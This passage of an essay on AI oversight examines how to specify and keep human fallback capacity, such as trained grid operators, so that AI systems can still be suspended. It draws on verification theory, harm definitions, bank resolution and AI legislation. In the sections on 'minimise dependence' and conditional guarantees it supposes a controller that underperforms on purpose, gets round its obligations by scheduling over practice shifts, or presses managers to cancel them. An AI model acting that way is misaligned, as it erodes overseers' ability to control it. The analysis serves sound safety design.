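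Such proofs may also be out of reach. When modellers assign probabilities to everything, including people's behaviour, Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour's method can check a given formula in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the model. Dimitrova and colleagues show that once a formula ranges over all possible policies, no algorithm can decide every case, although they offer one procedure for proving some of these properties and another for refuting some. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Nondeterminism* (Ábrahám, Bartocci and colleagues, 2020) reaches a similar result and shows that the problem becomes decidable for policies that use neither memory nor chance, which would exclude a board that remembers its last review.

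The more serious objection is that honest learning by the board can count as a violation. Suppose engineers improve the controller until it forecasts shortfalls a day ahead and almost never requests a disconnection that an operator would refuse. After studying three years of records, the board reasonably concludes that it no longer needs the approval rule, and the chance that it relaxes the rule rises from 10 to 40 per cent. The system has then broken the bound, even though the fallback is as strong as before. A controller that reported a fault in its own forecasts would also break the bound if the report led the board to tighten the rule. Using the same AI as the baseline helps only until somebody improves the controller.

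Security researchers face a similar problem with passwords. A program that checks a password has to reveal whether the password was correct, so strict noninterference would forbid it to work. Clarkson and colleagues solve this by *declassification*, which permits one specified leak and forbids the rest. Their formula compares only those runs in which the answer about the password is the same. The specifiers could likewise compare only histories with the same performance record, r:

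| P(relax under π, given r) − P(relax under π₀, given r) | ≤ 0.05

The board may now learn from good performance. Full automation still violates the property if two boards with identical records would decide differently because a suspension would cost one $90m and the other $15m. But someone has to decide what belongs in the record. The cost of a suspension is certainly relevant to the decision, and if the record includes it, dependence influences the board through the permitted channel and full automation satisfies the property.

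### Dependence as harm

Another option is to write no special property for dependence and rely on a general rule against causing harm. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a formal definition of harm as a starting point for specifications. It comes from work by one of their co-authors, Joseph Halpern. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, give each outcome a utility u for the person concerned and add a default utility d, which represents what that person could expect. An action x that leads to outcome o harms the person if

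H1: u(o) < d

H2: for some alternative x′, doing x rather than x′ causes o rather than a better outcome o′

The default is meant to separate harming people from failing to benefit them. In one of the paper's examples, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so H2 holds, but he had no reason to expect them, so H1 fails. If Robin were Batman's caddy and had received new clubs at the start of every season, the default would be higher and Batman would have harmed him.

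In the grid example, suppose that after three years full automation has saved the region $200m and retained practice has saved it $190m, compared with never having had the system. The specifiers then receive the usual warning of a 2 per cent chance of a $1bn blackout. They pay $15m to suspend the system under retained practice, but let it run under full automation.

| Illustrative net gain over having no system ($m) | Full automation | Retained practice |
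|---|---|---|
| The warning was a false alarm | 200 | 175 |
| The danger was real | −800 | 175 |

In 98 cases out of 100, the warning is a false alarm, and full automation leaves the region better off than either default: life without the system, or life with retained practice and a working fallback. None of these cases counts as harm under the definition. In the other two cases there is a blackout, which counts as harm under either default. The definition therefore captures the dependence only after an accident, although the specifiers were under the same pressure in all 100 cases.

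The specifiers can change this by treating the ability to enforce a limit as valuable in itself. If they value it at $40m, retained practice is worth $215m in both rows, against $200m for full automation when there is no accident, so H2 now holds. H1 also holds, but only if the default entitles the region to a working fallback. If the default is life without the system, worth $40m here, H1 fails because the region is still far above it. Dependence can therefore count as a harm under the definition even when everyone is better off with the system, but only if the specifiers have written both judgements into it. Beckers and colleagues regard the flexible default as a strength, because it shows exactly what people disagree about.

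The range of alternatives in the model matters just as much. In another of their examples, a self-driving car steers into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car, and its passenger, Bob, is injured. If the model contains only two options, hitting the fence and doing nothing, the manufacturer can argue that the alternative was worse. Bob adds a third option, in which the car alerts him and he steers clear. A grid company could defend full automation in the same way, by modelling only a choice between this controller and no controller. Nobody can blame the system for not offering the practice shift unless the model includes it among the system's possible actions.

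The definition has one clear advantage over the baseline cap. Its notion of causation is built for cases where a second cause would have produced the same outcome. In the paper's example, Batman dies of a heart attack just before he is hit by a cannonball that would have killed him anyway. A simple comparison with what would have happened without the heart attack implies that it made no difference. Beckers and colleagues hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him, so the heart attack counts as the cause of death. Similarly, if a nearly identical rival would also have emptied the control room, the specifiers can hold fixed the fact that the rival never ran the grid. The installed controller then counts as a cause of the dependence, although the baseline cap would not have counted it as a violation.

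*Counterfactual harm* (2022) criticises the definition for counting an action as harmful when it causes someone's utility to fall below the default, even if the action isn't intuitively harmful. The paper compares what someone did with a default action instead of a default utility. Beckers and colleagues object that, on such accounts, whoever performs the default action can never do harm, even a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug to which the patient has a terrible and very rare reaction. If full automation becomes normal practice in the grid industry and modellers adopt it as the default action, no controller that follows it could be found to have harmed anyone through dependence.

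### Why "minimise dependence" will not do

Dalrymple and colleagues require that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely, so that once it has done so there is no further pressure to optimise. This rules out instructing the system to minimise dependence, even though that may seem safer than setting a threshold.

With "minimise dependence", that point may never come. After the controller has left the operators a fifth of the shifts, it could leave them a quarter. It could also perform badly on purpose to keep them alert, or press the company to cancel retirements. Even zero would not be the minimum, because dependence would become negative if the operators became better than they were in year zero. The controller's ordinary work would suffer throughout.

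Rescaling does not solve the problem. The specifiers could satisfy the formal rule that a specification takes values between 0 and 1 by defining a score that approaches 1 as the number of operators grows. But the score would never reach 1, so adding another operator would always raise it.

A bound works because once the system meets it, the system can focus on balancing the grid. If the specifiers require dependence to stay below $10m, retained practice meets the requirement in year three, at $5m, and the system has no reason to reduce dependence further. Someone still has to choose the $10m, and a bound set too high would permit most of the damage. But people can debate that number in public, which they could not do if the instruction had no threshold.

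### When the company has a part to play

No controller can hold the floor if the company sends nobody to the practice shifts, so the specifiers need a conditional guarantee, in which the system keeps its part as long as the company staffs the shifts and holds the drills. The obvious way to write it is

□ (staffed and drilled) → □ (n ≥ 20)

This formula has a loophole. An implication is true whenever its first half is false, so a single missed drill in year five would excuse a system that had emptied the control room by year two. A better version uses the operator W, "until, if ever":

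(n ≥ 20) W not (staffed and drilled)

The floor must now hold until the company first fails to do its part. This is still rather lenient, since one missed drill would permanently end the system's obligations. The specifiers can add duties that never lapse, such as leaving the shifts free and the manuals intact. Dalrymple and colleagues propose something similar for self-driving cars, where a smaller core specification still applies outside the conditions engineers designed the car for.

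The system must also not cause the failure that releases it from the requirement. Otherwise, a controller could satisfy the formula by scheduling its own work over a practice shift and then treating the shift as unstaffed. A rule against taking shifts back would prevent this, but it is harder to prevent a controller from truthfully reminding the managers every month how much the practice shift costs until they cancel it.

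Each part of the guarantee needs a different kind of evidence. The system must leave a fifth of the shifts free and hand over control when the operators arrive, and the verifier can prove that it does as easily as it proves the approval rule. An inspector can check the staffing and the drills. Whether this much practice keeps at least 20 people able to run the grid for five years has to be measured, and the guarantee is no stronger than the data behind it.

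The specifiers also need to know promptly when the condition fails. If the company stops staffing the shifts, nearly all the operators will still be in practice after a month, but most of the fallback will be gone after three years.

### Detecting the pressure itself

The table compares the five properties in year three, using four versions of the grid and the practice baseline.

| Illustrative verdict in year three | Full automation | Retained practice | Excellent system, 40 operators | Manuals deleted, 40 operators |
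|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor of 20 operators | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Cost cap of $20m | Fails | Passes | Passes until year seven | Fails |
| Recoverability in four weeks | Fails if few would return | Passes | Passes | Fails if rewriting takes longer |
| At most $10m above the baseline | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| No influence on the decision | Fails | Passes | Fails if its record persuades the board | Fails if the cost sways the board |

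Only the cost cap and the baseline cap measure the cost of enforcing a limit, so only they detect the pressure itself. Of the two, only the baseline cap can distinguish that pressure from the appeal of a better system. The floor and recoverability detect preconditions. A suspension will probably be costly in a region that fails them, but it may also be costly in one that passes.

The no-influence property tests for a possible effect of the pressure. A stubborn board might have a 10 per cent chance of relaxing the rule whether a suspension cost $15m or $90m. The property would hold for that board, but the region would still have to pay $90m to enforce its limit.

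This makes the baseline cap the best candidate for defining a violation, with retained practice as the baseline and the company's duties as a condition. However, nobody can observe the cost of a suspension without carrying one out. The floor is a poorer definition but a useful warning, because the company can count its operators every month, and under full automation the count falls below 20 operators one year before the board's review.

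## Keeping a fallback so that limits can still be enforced

Counting the operators every month only helps if somebody acts on the count. When the AI system arrives, the specifiers could announce that they will suspend it whenever it becomes dangerous, however much disruption that causes. A company that believed them would keep its operators in practice so that it could cope with a suspension. But the company has good reason to doubt them, and more reason as the operators leave.

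### Why a promise to suspend loses credibility

Economists call this a time-inconsistency problem. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government that always makes the best decision for its current situation can do worse than one bound by a rule. This holds even if the government knows exactly what its policies will do and everybody agrees on its aims. In one of their examples, society would be best off if nobody built houses on a flood plain. Once the houses are there, though, the government's best choice is to pay for dams and levees, and people build because they expect it to do so.

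Let x₁ be what people do first, π₂ what the government does afterwards, and S how well society does overall. The best plan made in advance would take account of

(effect of π₂ on x₁) × (effect of x₁ on S)

By the time the government chooses π₂, people have already chosen x₁, so this product drops out of the government's calculation. Kydland and Prescott stress that such a government considers the whole future and so isn't short-sighted. But it has no reason to consider how people's expectations of its decision shaped what they did earlier.

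On the grid, x₁ is the company's decision whether to keep its operators in practice, and π₂ is the specifiers' decision in year three. Suppose the company keeps whatever the AI system saves, so practice shifts cost it $10m over three years (all figures for the grid are again illustrative). If it pays for the shifts, a suspension costs $15m. When the specifiers receive a warning that makes a suspension worth $20m, they order one, and the company bears much of the cost. If it doesn't pay for the shifts, a suspension costs $90m, and the specifiers let the system run. By not paying for the shifts, the company therefore saves both the $10m and its share of the cost of a suspension.

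The calculation changes if the company is certain that a warning will come and that the specifiers will suspend the system anyway. Without practised operators, it would then bear $45m of the $90m. Spending $10m on practice would save it at least $30m.

But the specifiers would be promising to spend $90m to avoid an expected loss of $20m. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* describes the same difficulty with a strict rule against bailouts, which would deny help even to innocent people whose homes stood beside a river that seldom floods. The public has seen earlier governments help such people, so it may not believe that the government will refuse this time.

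A law against building on the flood plain would work better, because the government would never have to choose between paying for dams and abandoning the houses. For the grid, the equivalent is to require a fallback from the start.

The flood plain comparison is imperfect. People build on a flood plain partly because they expect protection, but a grid company may lay off its operators just because automation is cheaper, without considering a suspension. Time inconsistency explains why the specifiers' promise would not prevent the layoffs.

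### Why the trigger must come early

A requirement to keep a fallback is also a limit, and enforcing it has a cost too. Suppose the specifiers set a floor of 20 trained operators and wait to act until the region has nearly reached it. Under full automation, 22 operators are left after one year. If new operators need a year of training, only 12 of the 22 will remain when the recruits qualify. The specifiers cannot credibly threaten to suspend the system for the breach, because the shortage of operators makes a suspension so costly. They may decide to lower the floor to 10, for the same sensible reasons that would lead them to drop the approval rule.

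To hold the floor, the company has to start training replacements when the number of operators is still at least

floor ÷ (share who remain after a year)^(years of training)

| Illustrative trigger for a floor of 20 | Training takes one year | Training takes two years |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation, 45 per cent lost each year | 37 operators, reached after about seven weeks | 67 operators, more than the region ever had |
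| Operators keep a fifth of the shifts, 10 per cent lost each year | 23 operators, reached after about five years | 25 operators, reached after about four and a half years |

The calculation assumes that operators keep leaving at the same rate during the training. The company could slow the loss by immediately giving operators more shifts, which costs least while they are still good at the work. The specifiers could therefore make the first response small and automatic. For example, whenever the count falls below the trigger, the AI system could hand back two more shifts a week until the count recovers. A board could still repeal such a rule, but it would have to act openly and would save very little.

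### Banks with plans for their own failure

Banking regulators have tried to make a similar promise credible. People expect a government to rescue a bank that is too big to fail, even if it has said it won't. In 2011 the G20 countries endorsed an international standard that requires authorities to plan for the failure of such banks. The plans describe *resolution*, which keeps a bank's essential services running while its investors bear the losses. Its main tool is bail-in, in which the authority wipes out the shareholders and turns some of the bank's debt into new shares. The plans reduce the damage from letting a bank fail, much as trained operators reduce the damage from suspending an AI system.

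The standard had its first large test in March 2023. The Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) reviews it. In the summer of 2022, the Swiss regulator, FINMA, had begun preparing intensively for a possible failure of Credit Suisse. It valued the bank twice, worked through legal problems with foreign regulators, and cut the time it needed for a resolution to five days, from between seven and ten. The plan was ready on Sunday 19 March. Under it, the bank would have reopened on Monday with core capital equal to about 44 per cent of its risk-weighted assets.

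The Swiss authorities chose a takeover by UBS instead. They supported it with two central-bank facilities of up to CHF 100bn each, a state guarantee against CHF 9bn of losses, and an emergency decree that denied both banks' shareholders a vote on the deal. They feared that turning more than CHF 50bn of debt into shares, days after several American banks had failed, would frighten markets around the world.

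The Financial Stability Board concludes that its framework is sound because the resolution plan gave the Swiss authorities a workable alternative. The Board was judging its own standard, but its conclusion has some support. FINMA said it would have begun the resolution that same Sunday if the two banks had not reached an agreement, and the authorities had rejected nationalisation early on. Holders of about CHF 16bn of the bank's riskiest bonds lost everything, but shareholders, who would have received nothing in a resolution, received CHF 3bn in UBS shares. Global Relay's *How recent bank failures provide lessons for crisis management* also notes that the resolution plan would have involved less public support.

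The authorities may have overestimated the danger of using the plan. Large investors interviewed for the review had expected a resolution and saw the bank's troubles as specific to that bank. A Swiss expert group reported that most of the people it interviewed considered a global crisis much less likely than the central bank and finance ministry did, though they were speaking months later, when it was easier to be calm. Even so, specifiers with a good fallback could likewise overestimate how much harm using it would do.

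The takeover may also be hard to repeat. As the Financial Stability Board points out, such mergers make large banks larger, and the next bank to fail may be too large for anyone to buy.

The American authorities had much less time. Silicon Valley Bank had grown so quickly that it had only recently come under the rules on resolution planning. Depositors withdrew more than $40bn on 9 March and were about to withdraw another $100bn. The authorities used an emergency exception to stop the panic from spreading through uninsured deposits. According to the Financial Stability Board, they did so more because the bank resembled others than because of its size. A regulator that required fallbacks only for the largest AI systems could similarly miss a small one whose failure would cast doubt on every system like it.

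### Exit plans for technology suppliers

The European Union's *Digital Operational Resilience Act* (DORA, 2022) requires financial firms to prepare for the loss of a technology supplier. Firms must have an exit strategy for any technology service that supports a critical or important function, and must be able to leave without disrupting their business, breaking other rules or giving clients a worse service. They must identify alternatives and plan how to move the work to another supplier or back in-house. They must also test the plan "sufficiently" and review it periodically.

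European supervisors directly oversee the suppliers they designate as critical. Their criteria for designation come close to measuring dependence in the sense used for the grid. They include whether real alternatives exist and how much money, time and risk would be involved in moving the data and the work elsewhere.

The rules are less well suited to an AI system that has become dangerous. Contracts for critical functions must include a transition period, during which the supplier continues the service while the customer moves. This helps a customer who is leaving because of a price rise, but an AI system that needs to stop today would keep running during that period. The firm would need a fallback it could use immediately. DORA requires contingency measures to keep the business going, but a supervisor would have to check that they work without the AI system.

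There is little evidence yet of what DORA has achieved. Arthur Cox's *A Practitioners Guide to IT Outsourcing*, summarising banks' outsourcing registers, classes about 82 per cent of critical or important arrangements as "difficult" to substitute and reintegrate. The European Central Bank found that external outsourcing had risen from 6.8 to 7.2 per cent of banks' administrative expenses by the end of 2023. DORA took effect in January 2025, so the central bank's figures describe the problem the regulation was meant to address.

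Britain also places duties on suppliers. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Regulators' rules, in force since January 2025, require such a supplier to test how it would cope with severe disruption, report serious incidents and prepare for an orderly end to its services. Banks remain responsible for their own arrangements. The British regime is also too new for anyone to know whether it makes suppliers easier to leave.

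### California's shutdown clause

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to switch them off. It initially covered models that cost more than $100m to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Before training one, a developer had to be able to carry out a prompt "full shutdown" of the training, the model and every derivative it controlled. The developer also had to describe in a safety protocol when it would carry out a shutdown, and publish the protocol with sensitive parts removed. The protocol resembles the advance rule that Kydland and Prescott recommend, although the developer could change it if it published the new version within 30 days.

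The bill also required developers to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. This is reasonable, because switching off a grid controller could leave a city without power. But the clause did not require anyone to reduce the risk beforehand. The more a region depended on a model, the stronger the developer's lawful reason would be to leave it running. The developer could have done little about this alone, because the grid company employs the operators.

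Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and California enacted a narrower law, SB 53, in 2025. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 1011* (2026) summarises SB 53 as requiring large developers to adopt protocols for catastrophic risks, disclose information about their models and report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. SB 53 dropped the vetoed bill's requirement for a shutdown capability.

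State senator Jerry McNerney has since tried to protect the people who could take over from AI. LegiScan's *CA SB833* (2025) shows that his bill on human oversight of AI in critical infrastructure passed the Senate by 37 votes to none, then stalled in an Assembly committee. His second attempt, SB 1011, covered only electricity and gas. It would have directed the state's utility regulator to require human approval of high-risk AI and to ensure that AI did not displace employees "needed" for safe, affordable and reliable service. It would also have let the regulator ban a model that threatened such service.

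The Senate Rules Committee's analysis puts the regulator's costs in the high hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, which customers would pay through their utility bills. It does not estimate what utilities would spend on keeping staff. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill defined AI broadly enough to cover decades of standard grid software. A group of public utilities called parts of the bill a paper exercise. LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026) records that the bill moved to the inactive file on 28 May 2026 at McNerney's request.

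Even if the bill had passed, much would have depended on how the regulator interpreted "needed". The invented region needs 7 operators while the AI system is working, but many more to suspend the system with tolerable disruption. A regulator that considered only normal service could have approved a control room with too few operators for a suspension.

### Four ways to keep a fallback

People can keep the legal power to switch off an AI system after they have lost the practical ability to do it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that handing work to AI does not in itself mean a permanent loss of control, because people may still have effective decision rights, replacement options and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Their failure-mode analysis is conceptual and gives no probabilities, but these three conditions make a useful checklist. For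 example, a safety board that can suspend the AI running a power grid, but has nobody to run the grid instead, has a decision right without a replacement option.

In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Kim, Lee and colleagues urge AI safety researchers to study "AI lock-in", meaning excessive reliance that erodes people's skills and leaves society vulnerable if AI systems become unavailable or compromised. They use detailed scenarios to argue that lock-in has already begun and that people must act before it becomes irreversible. Scenarios can't show how quickly lock-in is happening, but the grid's early triggers support their case for acting early.

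**Regular operation without the system** keeps operators in practice and shows the specifiers what a suspension would involve. On the invented grid, it costs $10m over three years. The company will want to schedule practice for quiet nights, when mistakes do less harm, so the operators may never learn to handle a storm. The simulation by Park and colleagues also suggested that a little practice may not be enough.

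The company could also keep its staff without giving them work at the controls. If an operator costs $150,000 a year, keeping the other 33 would cost about $5m a year. They would know the grid and could answer a call at short notice, but their skills would fade without practice. Good operators might also leave if they had nothing to do.

**A second supplier** protects the region if the first goes bankrupt or demands unacceptable terms, but the company would have to pay for another contract and integrate and approve another system. A second supplier gives much less protection against faults in the AI itself because, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, failures can become correlated when institutions depend on shared models or infrastructure. Suppose each supplier's system has a 5 per cent chance in a given year of developing a fault serious enough to require suspension. If the faults are independent,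 the chance of losing both systems that year is 0.25 per cent. If two of those five percentage points come from a fault they share, the chance is about 2.1 per cent, roughly eight times as high.

Two suppliers' AI systems may also both fail to meet a limit when the specifiers tighten it. Older software that follows fixed rules would be a less efficient substitute, but it is less likely to share the AI systems' faults. Neither kind of substitute maintains the human operators' skills.

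A rehearsed handover mainly makes it easier to move to the fallback. The company has to pay for staff time and accept somewhat worse service during the drill. FINMA's experience suggests that preparation can save days when time is short. But a handover that goes well for an afternoon does not show that the operators could keep the grid running for four weeks. A drill also won't show whether the specifiers would order a real suspension unless they take part and practise deciding with incomplete information. The Financial Stability Board recommends that authorities test their decision-making as well as their procedures.

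### When a fallback does more harm than good

Practising with a worse method can hurt people. In the Norwegian colonoscopy trial, inexperienced doctors found polyps slightly less often after the AI software was removed. If the software explains the difference, doctors practising without it would find no polyp in about three more patients out of every hundred. Those patients would be left worse off to protect others from a failure that might never happen.

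Simulators avoid some of this harm, and airlines already use them to train pilots for emergencies. They help less when the specifiers suspend an AI system because the world has stopped behaving as the model predicted. If engineers built the simulator from the same model, operators will have practised for the wrong conditions.

A fallback can also cost more than it saves. On the grid, practice shifts cost $10m over three years and cut the cost of a suspension from $90m to $15m. The table shows how likely a warning about a $1bn blackout must be during those three years for the shifts to pay for themselves.

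| Illustrative chance of a blackout when the warning comes | Expected loss if the system keeps running ($m) | Gain from having kept practice ($m) | Chance of a warning needed to justify the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 20 | 5 | Not worthwhile even if the warning is certain |
| 5 per cent | 50 | 35 | 29 per cent |
| 9 per cent | 90 | 75 | 13 per cent |

In the original example, where the warning was of a 2 per cent chance of a blackout, the region would do better to skip the practice shifts and accept the risk. Requiring a fallback for every useful machine would therefore waste a lot of money. A fallback is much easier to justify when an AI system could cause a very large loss, or could stop working without anybody choosing to suspend it. If a cyberattack disabled the grid controller for four weeks, the region would bear the $90m cost whether or not it thought a shutdown worthwhile.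 A 13 per cent chance of such an outage would be enough to justify the practice shifts.

These calculations are for the region as a whole. A company that pays for a fallback may still lose business to a cheaper rival that doesn't, as Kulveit and colleagues would expect. The rival may do well for years before anyone needs a fallback. A legal requirement removes that disadvantage among the companies it covers, and a grid company with a local monopoly can recover the cost from its customers if the regulator agrees. An exporter that competes with companies in other countries has no such protection, so its government may be reluctant to impose the requirement.
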